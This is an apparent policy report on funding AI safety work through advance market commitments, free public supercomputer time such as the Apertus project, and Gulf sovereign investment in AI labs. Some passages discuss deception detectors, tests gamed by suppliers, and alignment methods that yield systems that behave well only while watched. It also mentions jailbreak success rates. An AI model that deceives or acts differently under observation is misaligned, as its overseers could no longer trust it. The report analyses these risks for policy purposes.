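| Machine-checked proofs that critical software is correct | A mathematical statement of what the program must do | A proof checker, once experts have approved the statement | One proven component | Prove something too weak to matter |
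| Tools that detect deception in AI models | The share of lies to catch, and the false alarms allowed | A testing body with secret test models | A year's monitoring of one model | Learn the quirks of the test models |
| A method for aligning systems more capable than people | None that researchers agree on | Nobody is clearly qualified | Unclear | Produce a system that behaves well while people are watching |

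Advance market commitments are well suited to proofs that software does what it should. A government could list 500 pieces of software that banks, hospitals and power grids rely on, state what each must do, and promise $2 million for the first accepted proof of each, a total commitment of $1 billion. A research group with a $50 million annual budget could support itself with 25 proofs a year, or about one every two weeks, so it wouldn't have to wait long for its money. Because a program would check the proofs, the group needn't fear that an official who dislikes it or wants to protect a budget will find a reason not to pay.

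As with ARIA's proofs, though, a proof is only as good as the statement it proves. For example, a program that does nothing will satisfy a requirement never to leak a password. The government would therefore have to get its own experts to write the statements and let outsiders look for flaws in them before offering any money. It would also need something like the vaccine scheme's price cap, perhaps a duty to update each proof for a small fixed fee when the code changes. It should also let the $2 million fall over time, because a price fixed for ten years could become far too generous within two. ARIA cancelled its £18 million award because AI models were about to make the work much easier.

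This work would be useful because it would make the software around an AI model safer, but it wouldn't help determine whether the model itself is trying to deceive anyone.

**Deception detectors** are harder to specify, and a buyer who specified one carelessly would pay for something useless. Suppose a detector catches 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, then in a million answers the detector will catch 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real, and people would soon stop checking them. For even half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one honest answer in 10,000.

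A testing body could measure both rates on models that it had secretly trained to lie. But these models may differ internally from ones that learned to lie without anyone intending it. A supplier that can take the test repeatedly will also learn what the test models have in common, and may build a detector for that. With billions of dollars at stake, some supplier surely will, so the testing body would have to keep making new models and limit attempts. Even then, passing would only show that the detector works on the kinds of lies the testers had thought of.

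Vaccine economists have faced a similar problem. Kremer and colleagues accept that nobody can write a complete specification for a product that is years away, so a worthless product may meet the specification. Giving the buyer wide discretion to reject products doesn't solve this, because the firm will then fear that the buyer will use that discretion to avoid paying. The firm and the buyer also can't be trusted to reject a bad product together, because they could approve it and split the committed money.

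An advance market commitment for vaccines can guard against buying one that doesn't work by making the user pay a small part of the price. A country that has to contribute won't order a vaccine that doesn't work, and without orders the fund pays nothing. This safeguard has been called a "kill switch". For AI, its strength would depend heavily on who the user was. A developer about to release a model might be quite happy with a detector that never flags a problem. A bank that lets AI agents move its customers' money has a better reason to want one that works, so a commitment should probably subsidise purchases by banks, insurers and hospitals before purchases by the labs.

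An advance market commitment can't currently pay for aligning systems more capable than people, because there is still no acceptance test for that work. Good behaviour during a test proves little, and a judge may be unable to check what such a system does. The government could withhold payment for ten years to see whether anything went wrong, but few labs could wait that long, and if the method failed badly, keeping the money might not make up for the harm.

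A buyer could run a narrower test, in which people with no medical training use the method to supervise an AI model on medical questions and doctors check the answers afterwards. A method that fails is probably no good, but a pass would show only that the method worked in a case where somebody could still check the answers, and later nobody will be able to. A government that offered $5 billion for passing would get methods tuned to the test, and might well believe it had solved alignment. For now, it would do better to fund such experiments with grants.

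### Proposals so far

Detailed proposals for advance market commitments for AI safety are hard to find. Pinsent (2024), in *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, shared Nan Ransohoff's essay on the mechanism on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who fund and work on AI safety post. One reader replied that a group was thinking about a commitment for AI safety credits and invited others to join. The reply didn't explain what a credit would be, who would buy it or for how much.

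The missing definition is a serious problem. Carbon credits work because a ton of carbon dioxide is much the same whoever removes it, so buyers can compare the tons removed by a machine in Iceland with those removed by crushed rock on a field. Safety research has no such common unit for adding up, for example, ten proofs and a deception detector.

Other proposals are related but different:

- *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major safety breakthroughs, for example in understanding what happens inside a model. That would be a prize, with the financing problems of any large prize.
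- The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants US policy to shape market incentives so that companies bear the costs and benefits of AI safety and security. A commitment could be one way to do it, but so could liability law or insurance.
- The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* announces a year of consultations on tools to help poorer countries' governments buy better AI and encourage companies to make it. The same think tank turned Kremer's idea into a practical plan in 2005, so it knows the mechanism well. Its concern here is quality in general.

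### Waiting to be paid

The supplier carries the costs until delivery. Donald Light, a health policy professor, sat on the working group behind the 2005 vaccine plan and declined to endorse it, partly for this reason. He objected in *Making Practical Markets for Vaccines* (Light 2005) that only big Western companies had the cash to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and wait years for a payment that might never come. He also cited a study by the economist Amy Finkelstein. It found that a lasting $1 increase in a vaccine's expected yearly revenue raised yearly research spending by only 6 cents, and that large firms responded by testing vaccines they had already discovered. Light's forecast that the scheme would suit late-stage products held up well in the pneumococcal case.

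Light wanted milestone payments along the way, like those NASA made to SpaceX, but the group rejected them as push funding. Gavi has since softened its position a little. Under its published terms (Gavi, 2025), its scheme for vaccine makers in Africa combines a payment per dose with a milestone payment when the World Health Organization approves a vaccine for purchase by UN agencies, though the milestone payment still comes after the research.

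A lab could show a binding commitment to its bank or investors to reassure them that it will have a customer if its product works. They would still lose their money if the product failed, which is usually the bigger risk in safety research, so they would ask for a high return, as a prize contestant's backers would. Large commitments, like prizes, would also tend to go to companies that already sell products. A new lab with no products would do best with a commitment to buy many small units that it can deliver quickly.

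Past commitments have also been small compared with AI labs' costs. The whole pneumococcal fund would cover a follower lab's costs for nine months, and Frontier's $1.8 billion would cover them for about eleven. Warp Speed's $29.2 billion, spent during a global emergency, would pay for just under a year of research at a frontier lab.

In return, a lab gets some protection from its customer. If an independent body holds the money and a proof checker determines who gets it, a minister who dislikes what the lab says can't simply let the contract lapse. Anthropic would have been in a stronger position with such a buyer than it was with the Pentagon. But the protection lasts only as long as the fund, and a government could still write the next specification so that someone else wins.

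Suppliers know this and try to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues warn of strong lobbying by companies to include their own approach and exclude their rivals'. They also expect politicians to prefer products that are nearly ready, because a vaccine that arrives after they leave office won't help them win elections. In AI safety, that preference would favour software security over research into how models form goals, as the British programmes have begun to do.

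A lab would gradually come to plan its research around the contract's specification. Pfizer and GSK expanded their factories only as far as their contracts required, although countries wanted more, and MSF estimates that 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine because of the shortages that followed. A lab paid for detectors that catch 95% of planted lies has little reason to spend another year on the remaining 5%, or to ask whether planted lies are the right thing to look for. It also has a reason to keep its methods secret until it has been paid. Light raised this concern about vaccines, where public funding had encouraged scientists to share. Secrecy would be worse in AI safety, because a lab that finds a way to spot deception ought to tell every other lab within a week.

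Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, some for products that are nearly ready and some for distant ones, so that politicians get an early success. A government could do this with commitments for proofs and detectors, and pay winners only if they publish their methods.

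## Can free public computing time replace revenue?

A lab can get free time on government computers before it has any results, so it doesn't have to borrow against a prize or a promised purchase. The United States, Britain and the European Union offer free time, and India sells it at a heavy discount. These schemes can meet most of the computing needs of a research group that works with small or openly available models. But the largest standard awards in Britain and the EU are worth less than $7 million each, and the lab still has to pay its own staff.

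### How a lab gets the time

Most schemes measure awards in GPU hours. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI work.

Britain's main public machine for AI, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three ways to get computing time. Any British researcher can ask for up to 10,000 GPU hours and a small company for up to 20,000, each for three months. Larger projects can get between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours over six or twelve months.

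The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) sets out the rules for the larger projects. Each applicant had to review up to five other proposals, and anyone who didn't finish on time had their own application rejected. UKRI, the research funder, then sorted the proposals into three tiers and could draw lots within the top two if there weren't enough computing hours for all of them. With a lottery, reviewers don't have to claim to see fine differences between good proposals, but a lab with an excellent one may still get nothing. The call offered 8 million hours, about a sixth of what the machine can supply in a year.

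The EU's "AI factories" are supercomputers with support staff. Time on them is free, but users must acknowledge it in their publications, take part in events to spread their results, and file a final report, according to the *FAQs* of EuroHPC JU, the body that runs the EU's supercomputers. According to IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a company can get 5,000 GPU hours within two working days, or a decision on 50,000 to 2.4 million hours two weeks after the cut-off date. Scientists who need the largest allocations wait much longer, because review takes six months and there are only two application dates a year (EUSPA, 2026). Industry can have up to 30% of the EU's share of the time, and small AI companies pay nothing (Adra, 2025).

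The American scheme, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), matches researchers with computers, data and models that agencies and companies contribute. It has no single machine of its own. The US National Science Foundation counts more than 800 projects since 2024 and over 25 private partners. UCR Research Computing's university guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), recommends the scheme for training jobs that need hundreds of chips and for credits to query OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

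India charges about ₹65 (roughly 70 cents) an hour for computing time. By March 2026 its government had 38,231 chips on offer through private cloud companies and had approved 190 projects, including 78 from government bodies and 46 from start-ups and other small firms (NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026)). The government is unusually willing to help companies build their own models, and it chose 12 start-ups from more than 500 proposals, according to PIB, its press office. *Number of Our Users*, on the official IndiaAI portal, lists ₹13.26 billion (about $145 million) in subsidies allocated so far. It is less clear how much of the capacity is used. According to veda.ng (2026), a personal website and so a weak source, the figures given to India's parliament don't show use on the scale of the announcements.

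### What the chips are worth

A lab that wins free time saves whatever it would have paid to rent the same chips. The GH200 contains a GPU of the same generation as NVIDIA's H100, which customers of specialist cloud companies were paying $2.74 an hour to rent in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Isambard-AI's 5,448 GH200 chips could supply 47.7 million GPU hours a year, which would be worth about $131 million at that price. At $2.29 an hour, the lowest GH200 price on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, they would be worth about $109 million.

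The table uses $2.74 throughout. Alps is the Swiss national supercomputer, and JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, is the largest machine in the EU's network. The last two columns show how long the equivalent amount of money would cover a follower lab's total costs ($2 billion a year) or a frontier lab's research costs ($30 billion a year).

| What the lab gets | GPU hours | Value | Follower lab | Frontier lab |
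|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest award in Britain's 2026 call | 1.4 million | $3.8 million | 17 hours | 1 hour |
| Largest EU award to a company | 2.4 million | $6.6 million | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year (5,448 chips) | 48 million | $131 million | 24 days | 38 hours |
| All of Alps for a year (10,752 chips) | 94 million | $258 million | 47 days | 3 days |
| All of JUPITER for a year (about 24,000 chips) | 210 million | $576 million | 15 weeks | 1 week |
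| A planned EU gigafactory for a year (100,000 chips) | 876 million | $2.4 billion | 14 months | 4 weeks |

A frontier lab's research compute budget, about $24 billion a year, is enough to rent roughly a million H100 GPUs around the clock. The Swiss supercomputer Alps has about 1% as many GPUs. Some American national laboratories have bigger machines than Germany's JUPITER, but those machines serve the government's own science and weapons work and its Genesis Mission for applying AI to research.

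The gigafactories are the only public machines in the table that could sustain a follower lab. The $2.4 billion estimate is probably too low because they will have newer chips. One such chip, the B200, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)). At that price, 100,000 chips would be worth $8.3 billion a year, more than a quarter of a frontier lab's research costs. But the EU hasn't built the gigafactories yet, and it plans to share them among many users. A lab that got 2% of one would have computing time worth $50 million to $170 million a year.

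### Apertus

BLOOM was the earliest well-known test of what public supercomputers can do. A collaboration of more than a thousand researchers trained the open, multilingual model in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It had 176 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns, and training took about 1.1 million GPU hours on 384 chips. Commercial labs soon released far more capable models.

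The best recent case is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained on the Alps supercomputer and released in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The team published everything, including the training data and code, and used only data whose owners had not opted out.

A common rule puts the number of calculations needed to train a model at six times its parameters times its tokens. The larger Apertus model learned from 15 trillion tokens:

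6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The team's own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. By the same rule, Apertus took about 16 times as much computation as BLOOM. Public machines still fell behind, because Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, or 64-fold over the three years between the two models.

The main training run took about 6 million GPU hours, excluding failures, restarts and early trouble. The team thinks anyone repeating it should allow 90 days on 4,096 chips, which is 8.8 million GPU hours, or $24 million. That much computing time is more than Britain's whole 2026 call offered and nearly four times the largest EU award to a company. The Swiss managed it because they had support outside ordinary calls. The national supercomputing centre, CSCS, committed more than 10 million GPU hours to the programme, and the board overseeing the two universities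 added its own money, according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the larger Apertus model against others of similar size, including Meta's Llama 3.3, which was released nine months before Apertus. They also tested it against OLMo 2, a model from the American nonprofit Allen Institute that is as open as Apertus but has fewer than half as many parameters.

| Test (score in %) | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
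|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 87.5 | 77.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 59.6 | 35.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 60.3 | 44.3 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
| Common sense in many languages | 55.3 | 53.8 | 53.0 |

Guessing would score 25% on the science test. Apertus did well in languages and translated Romansh, a Swiss language with few speakers, much better than Llama, but Llama answered questions about Switzerland better. Neither rival was among the leading models of the time, which were commercial and much larger. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that an engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus estimated that, at launch, it was about two years behind the best American models.

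Computing time doesn't explain most of the gap between Apertus and Llama, because Meta needed only about 7 million GPU hours for its model. Apertus was trained on more restricted data, and its developers hadn't yet applied the reinforcement learning that others use to improve mathematics and coding. A government that gave a lab the same chips as Meta would therefore not get the same model.

The team released version 1.5 in July 2026, adding image and audio understanding and improving reasoning. They trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens (Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*), which would take roughly 0.8 million GPU hours at the original rate. A single British award could therefore provide enough computing time for an upgrade of this size, but not for training the original model.

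### Research that fits

A group could use an award of 1.4 million GPU hours to train about 2,600 small models. This assumes that each model has 1 billion parameters and trains on 100 billion tokens, and that each GPU runs as fast as it did when training Apertus, at about 3 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Each model would then take around 540 GPU hours, worth $1,500. The group could vary one thing at a time, such as how often the training data shows people getting away with lies, and see which models start to deceive.

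The Apertus team ran an experiment of this type on its full-sized models. To stop the models from reciting their training data, the team did not train them to predict certain tokens, which it chose with a fixed formula applied to the 50 tokens before each one. The models were therefore never trained to predict every token of a passage, however often it appeared. To test this method, the team planted extracts from old books in the training data up to 128 times each. The models recited those extracts no better than ones they had never seen.

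The worst failures, the 22 of 10,672 extracts that a model reproduced most closely, were from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. Copies of these works appear all over the web in slightly different layouts. A different line break changes which tokens the formula leaves out, so the model learned the whole text from the copies combined. A lab without control of the training run could have noticed that the model was reciting these works but would have struggled to explain why.

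Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, also suits public machines. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes text, then train a second network to separate that activity into parts that people can understand. They need the model's weights, which they can download for Apertus and many other models. Apertus also comes with copies saved during training, so researchers can look for when a behaviour first appears. Evaluators can also run thousands of trials on open models.

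Free chips don't give researchers any deeper access to commercial models, though, and the American scheme's credits only let them put questions to one.

### Who pays the engineers?

A lab that gets free computing time still has to pay for expensive staff. The Apertus report names about 100 contributors, 17 of them in the core team. At $400,000 each, the core team alone would cost $6.8 million a year, although university pay is lower.

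The supercomputing centre did much of the other work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers adapted a machine for general science to train a large model. They traced unstable speeds to a fault in the chips' software, patched the operating system to stop crashes, and moved the data to faster storage. They also rewrote one mathematical step in the model, which made that step about 20% faster. Cloud companies include much of this work in the price of a rented chip. A lab using a public machine needs either its own specialists or a host as committed as the Swiss centre.

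The British scheme gives no cash and expects companies to spend their own money. Free computing may make up at most 70% of a small firm's project costs in applied research, and at most 45% for work closer to a product. If the computing is valued at market prices, a small firm with the full 1.4 million hours would have to spend at least $1.6 million of its own on applied research, or $4.7 million on work closer to a product. Universities are exempt, but a nonprofit lab doing applied work probably isn't, because the rule covers every non-academic organisation.

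For a research group with a hundred staff and a budget of $50 million a year, the largest British award would replace about 8% of its income. The rules don't limit how many applications an organisation can make. But even if the group won the entire call, it would receive computing hours worth $22 million and still have to find $40 million for staff.

### A committee in place of customers

Public computing time has an advantage over investment because nobody expects a return on it. The Apertus team could work on Romansh, and leave out data whose owners objected, without asking whether either would make money. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in an announcement from CSCS (2026) that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies", which few commercial labs could tell their investors.

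Not needing customers doesn't make a lab's model safe, though. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that 36% of human-written jailbreaks worked on the larger Apertus model, compared with 42% on Llama 3.3 and 10% on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Swiss programme aimed mainly for openness, legal compliance and independence from foreign suppliers, and it did best at those.

Other governments have their own aims. Britain's 2026 call gave priority to AI for scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology, but not to AI safety. A safety lab could have applied under scientific discovery, which includes new algorithms, but it would have been judged on how well it served the government's goal. Projects must also take place in Britain and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a government guide.

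An award of free computing time is less binding than a three-year contract to rent chips, and the time can run out or be stopped. Most awards last a year or less, and a lab that wants to continue has to apply again, possibly to a call with new priorities. The British government can also pause a project for urgent national needs, though it promises as much notice as possible. The American scheme was due to end in January 2026 before the government made it permanent, as GovExec (2026) reports. It now has $35 million over five years for a centre to run it (SDSC, 2026), and NSF ties its next phase to the White House's AI Action Plan.

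Sharing a machine also causes friction. When the Apertus team prepared its data, it slowed the storage that other scientists were using. When someone checked large numbers of websites to see what their owners wanted, the traffic looked like a cyberattack, and outside internet companies raised the alarm. If they had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated projects would have lost access to services they needed. Ibrahim reports that Apertus's share of Switzerland's public computing is debated, and any safety lab with a big allocation should expect climate scientists and physicists to object to its share too.

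Working openly is harder for a safety lab than for most users. Reviewers reward published results, but a group that finds a new way to jailbreak every leading model may need to keep it secret for months. The EU's formal duties are easier to meet, since a lab can file a report and speak at an event without revealing a dangerous method. A lab may also want to train a model to deceive or to sabotage software, solely to test detectors, and never release it. A computer built for open science, with hundreds of outside users, is a poor place to keep such a model.

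A government could avoid most of these problems by committing computing time to one programme for several years, as the Swiss did. A tenth of Isambard-AI would give a safety lab 4.8 million GPU hours a year, worth $13 million and enough to retrain the smaller Apertus model about seven times. The lab could plan its research around that and hire people for longer than a year, but it would need other funding for their salaries.

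## What do Gulf and other foreign governments pay labs for, and what do they gain?

Gulf governments can offer AI labs far more money and computing capacity than any public supercomputer programme, but they expect a return on nearly all of it. In some deals, a state buys model access for its officials or citizens, and this is the only type of deal that brings the lab revenue. In others, the state builds a data centre with a lab as its partner or tenant, or buys shares in the lab through a sovereign fund, which invests the state's money. Governments outside the Gulf have made similar deals.

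| Deal | What the lab gets | What the state gets | Revenue for the lab? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of model access | Payment, less the cost of serving the users | AI tools, sometimes adapted to the country | Yes |
| Joint data centre | Chips and power, which it usually has to rent | Local capacity, and often rent | No |
| Sovereign investment | Capital | Shares that gain value if the lab's sales grow | No |

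### ChatGPT for a whole country

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to supply governments with a version of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and to help them build data centres and set up funds for start-ups. Partner countries would in turn invest in Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI runs with Oracle and SoftBank. Because one package can combine a purchase, a building project and an investment, its headline value is a poor guide to what OpenAI will earn.

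That year, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, discussed giving every UK resident the paid version of ChatGPT, The Guardian reported. Kyle apparently never took the idea very seriously. It might have cost £2 billion (about $2.7 billion), which is more than a follower lab spends in a year, although OpenAI would have had to run the model for tens of millions of extra users.

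Such a contract would still be a bulk order for an ordinary product, and adapting the model to a country may have nothing to do with safety. A government could ask for better Arabic, or for a chatbot that avoids criticising the ruling family.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to sell AI as well as buy it. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that Peng Xiao, who runs the Abu Dhabi company G42, sees AI services as a possible export business. G42's controlling owner is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If a lab supplied the country's national AI service, its customer could therefore become a reseller or a competitor.

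### Two finished buildings in the UAE

The largest Gulf project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project with American partners. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include OpenAI.

| Part of the project | Capacity | Position in December 2026 |
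|---|---|---|
| Whole campus | 5 gigawatts | Announced, and probably being redesigned |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | Under construction, at a cost of $30 billion |
| First two buildings | 200 megawatts | Built, but not yet in service |

*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the two buildings were complete. Engineers still have to test them, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* says this commissioning phase is only now beginning. Nineteen months after the announcement, builders have finished 4% of the campus, and none of it is supplying customers.

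Even 4%, or 200 megawatts, is a lot of computing. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that would power roughly 100,000 chips, as many as the EU plans for one of its gigafactories.

The rest of the campus may never be built as announced. In March, during the Iran war, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's services in the region had not fully recovered by September. Iran's armed forces also named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread later phases across the country. They are considering air defences and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

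Saudi Arabia's main AI company, Humain, was launched in May 2025 and belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. That November, Humain and xAI announced plans for a Saudi data centre of more than 500 megawatts, which doesn't yet add to the capacity labs can use. Early in 2026, Humain said it had invested $3 billion in xAI. If the data centre opens, some of that money could return to Humain as rent.

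In a similar project in France, MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm, is working with the French state investment bank Bpifrance and the Paris lab Mistral on up to 3 gigawatts of capacity. Mistral would get priority access, which could be very valuable when chips are scarce, but it would presumably still have to pay for the capacity it used.

### Shares in three rival labs

Most of the Gulf money that has actually reached frontier labs has bought shares. Abu Dhabi launched MGX with G42 and the state fund Mubadala as founding partners, and MGX has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Varghese, in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, sets out its main deals:

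- **Anthropic:** MGX already owned shares when it co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026. It joined the $65 billion round in May and bought more in the November stock market listing.
- **OpenAI:** It co-led a $122 billion round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company.
- **xAI:** It joined a $20 billion round.

These sums are for whole rounds, and MGX supplied only part of each. Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined the same xAI round. It has also invested in Anthropic three times, in September 2025 and in February and May 2026, Zawya reports. Two Singaporean state funds, GIC and Temasek, also invested in Anthropic's May round, which GIC co-led, according to GIC (2026).

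At the closing price of $97.17 on Anthropic's first day of trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake. None of that gain goes to Anthropic, but it implies that MGX owns at least 206 million shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's 1.94 billion shares at 14.6% of the company, so MGX must own at least 1.5%. The true figure is higher, because MGX paid something for its shares.

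Gulf funds' stakes in the other two labs, xAI and OpenAI, are harder to work out. xAI's parent, SpaceX, listed in June, so a stake in xAI is now a much smaller percentage of a much larger company. OpenAI will probably not list until next year, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and until then it doesn't have to publish a table of its main shareholders.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share, so no Gulf fund could outvote them on those matters. Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company but have no votes.

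MGX's first fund has $49 billion in commitments from investors, enough to fund 20 months of research at a frontier lab. Hardly any other public payer could match that. But MGX owes its investors a return, so it can't easily support a lab that doesn't intend to sell anything. At their October review, its directors noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI, in which MGX holds shares.

### "No bad person should ever benefit"

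Anthropic used to be warier of Gulf money. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic declined Saudi investment, according to a CNBC report cited by The American Bazaar. But Abu Dhabi's Mubadala bought about $500 million of those shares, so Abu Dhabi still gained a stake in Anthropic, although the money went to FTX's creditors.

Dario Amodei had also argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, partly so that authoritarian states can't overpower them. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compares that argument with a July 2025 message to staff, leaked to WIRED, in which he announced that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar.

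According to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Amodei accepted that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators" and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and thought a lab that refused the money while its rivals accepted it would find it much harder to stay at the frontier.

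He said Anthropic would seek purely financial investment from the Gulf, but he still opposed putting large training clusters there because an authoritarian government could use them to gain military power or leverage over democracies. He expected investors to ask for more than shares, so he planned to see how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to anything else, and to refuse any other demands.

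Qatar's fund invested within two months. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* took the memo as a sign that even companies with an ethical reputation abandon their principles when they need money. That is a bit too simple, since Amodei kept one of the principles and explained to his staff why he was giving up the other. Anthropic is also not among the announced partners in Stargate UAE.

The line is still weaker than Amodei suggested, because MGX could sell its Anthropic shares and Abu Dhabi could use the profits to build the kind of data centre he didn't want it to have. MGX's paper gain on Anthropic equals two-thirds of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE.

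Amodei's claim that Anthropic would lose too much by refusing Gulf money also looks weaker now. By autumn 2026 Anthropic had spent very little of the money it had raised, and its listing brought in another $81.3 billion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Bloomberg, so others would surely have bought any that the Gulf funds didn't. Amodei couldn't have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was a small fraction of what it is today. Large early funding rounds may also have helped persuade chip suppliers to sign long contracts with the company. But a lab that made the same argument today would need to show that nobody else was willing to invest.

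### Influence without votes

An investor who can't win a vote can still decide whether to invest again. Amodei acknowledged in his memo that the implicit promise of future money gives a funder some soft power and makes it harder to refuse requests later. If a lab is burning cash and expects to raise more within the year, its executives will hesitate to publish a report on how Gulf police use AI, even if no investor has threatened to withhold money.

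Commercial investors can apply similar pressure through contract terms. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google has no vote, but that clause gives Anthropic a strong reason to sell more. A sovereign fund could ask for other conditions, such as an office in its country's capital or a national version of the model.

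This kind of influence should shrink once a lab goes public. Anthropic can now sell shares to almost anyone. If MGX sold its stake, the share price might fall, but Anthropic would lose no cash. A younger lab with only two willing investors has much less protection.

A lab can't replace chips on a state's own soil by finding another investor. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei warned that an undemocratic government could seize the data centres in its territory and run AI systems for its own ends. A milder government could delay permits, demand access to data or inspect the building. The lab could move its model only if it had spare chips elsewhere, which frontier labs rarely have.

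A host country's enemies can also disrupt a lab's computing. Amazon lost service in the UAE for months without having quarrelled with the country. A lab that put a tenth of its computing on the Abu Dhabi campus would have good reason to want the UAE's air defences to work, so it might find it awkward to oppose selling AI to the country's armed forces.

Supplying energy also gives the host government a less visible form of control. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). No lab could supply that much electricity itself. The state would set the price and, on the hottest days, decide whether to prioritise power for the data centres or for residents' air conditioning.

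### Washington's say over the chips

The US government pays for none of this, but it can stop most of it. Since 2023, American companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to ship the most advanced AI chips to the Gulf. The department can refuse, limit the number of chips, or require security measures and regular reports. It can't easily take back chips once they are installed, but they become outdated within a few years, and the owner then has to ask for another licence to replace them.

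In November 2025 the department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300 chips. That would fill about a third of the two finished buildings in Abu Dhabi. The remaining chips would need other licences, whether G42 or an American company held them.

The UAE agreed with Washington to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for access to the chips. Although the UAE was providing the money, it made the clearest concessions in any of the deals.

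The licences also keep a lab that uses Gulf computing just as dependent on the American government, even though Gulf investment can make it less dependent on American investors. If the Pentagon fell out with a lab that did much of its training in Abu Dhabi, the lab would still depend for its next chips on the Commerce Department, which ordered the suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026. There is no public evidence that officials have refused a Gulf licence to punish a particular lab, but they wouldn't need a new law to do so.

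### Has Gulf money changed what any lab does?

Supporters argue that foreign money makes a lab harder for any one government to coerce. The best evidence is that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the month MGX co-led the company's $30 billion funding round. But MGX also invests in OpenAI and xAI, which both accepted those terms, so its backing can't explain the difference.

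The other argument for these deals is that they share the benefits of AI more widely. Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, a supplier to Stargate UAE, predicts that the project will be able to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The buildings have not opened yet. If he is right, the benefits will reach one of the world's richest countries.

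Critics fear that a lab will swap pressure from consumers for the interests of states that its own mission warns about. It probably wouldn't be a swap, because a lab with Gulf shareholders still has the usual commercial pressure from investors, and possibly political pressure as well. MGX said that Anthropic's May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", and Zawya's report on Qatar's investment uses almost the same words. This suggests that both came from Anthropic's announcement, so they aren't good evidence of what either fund wants.

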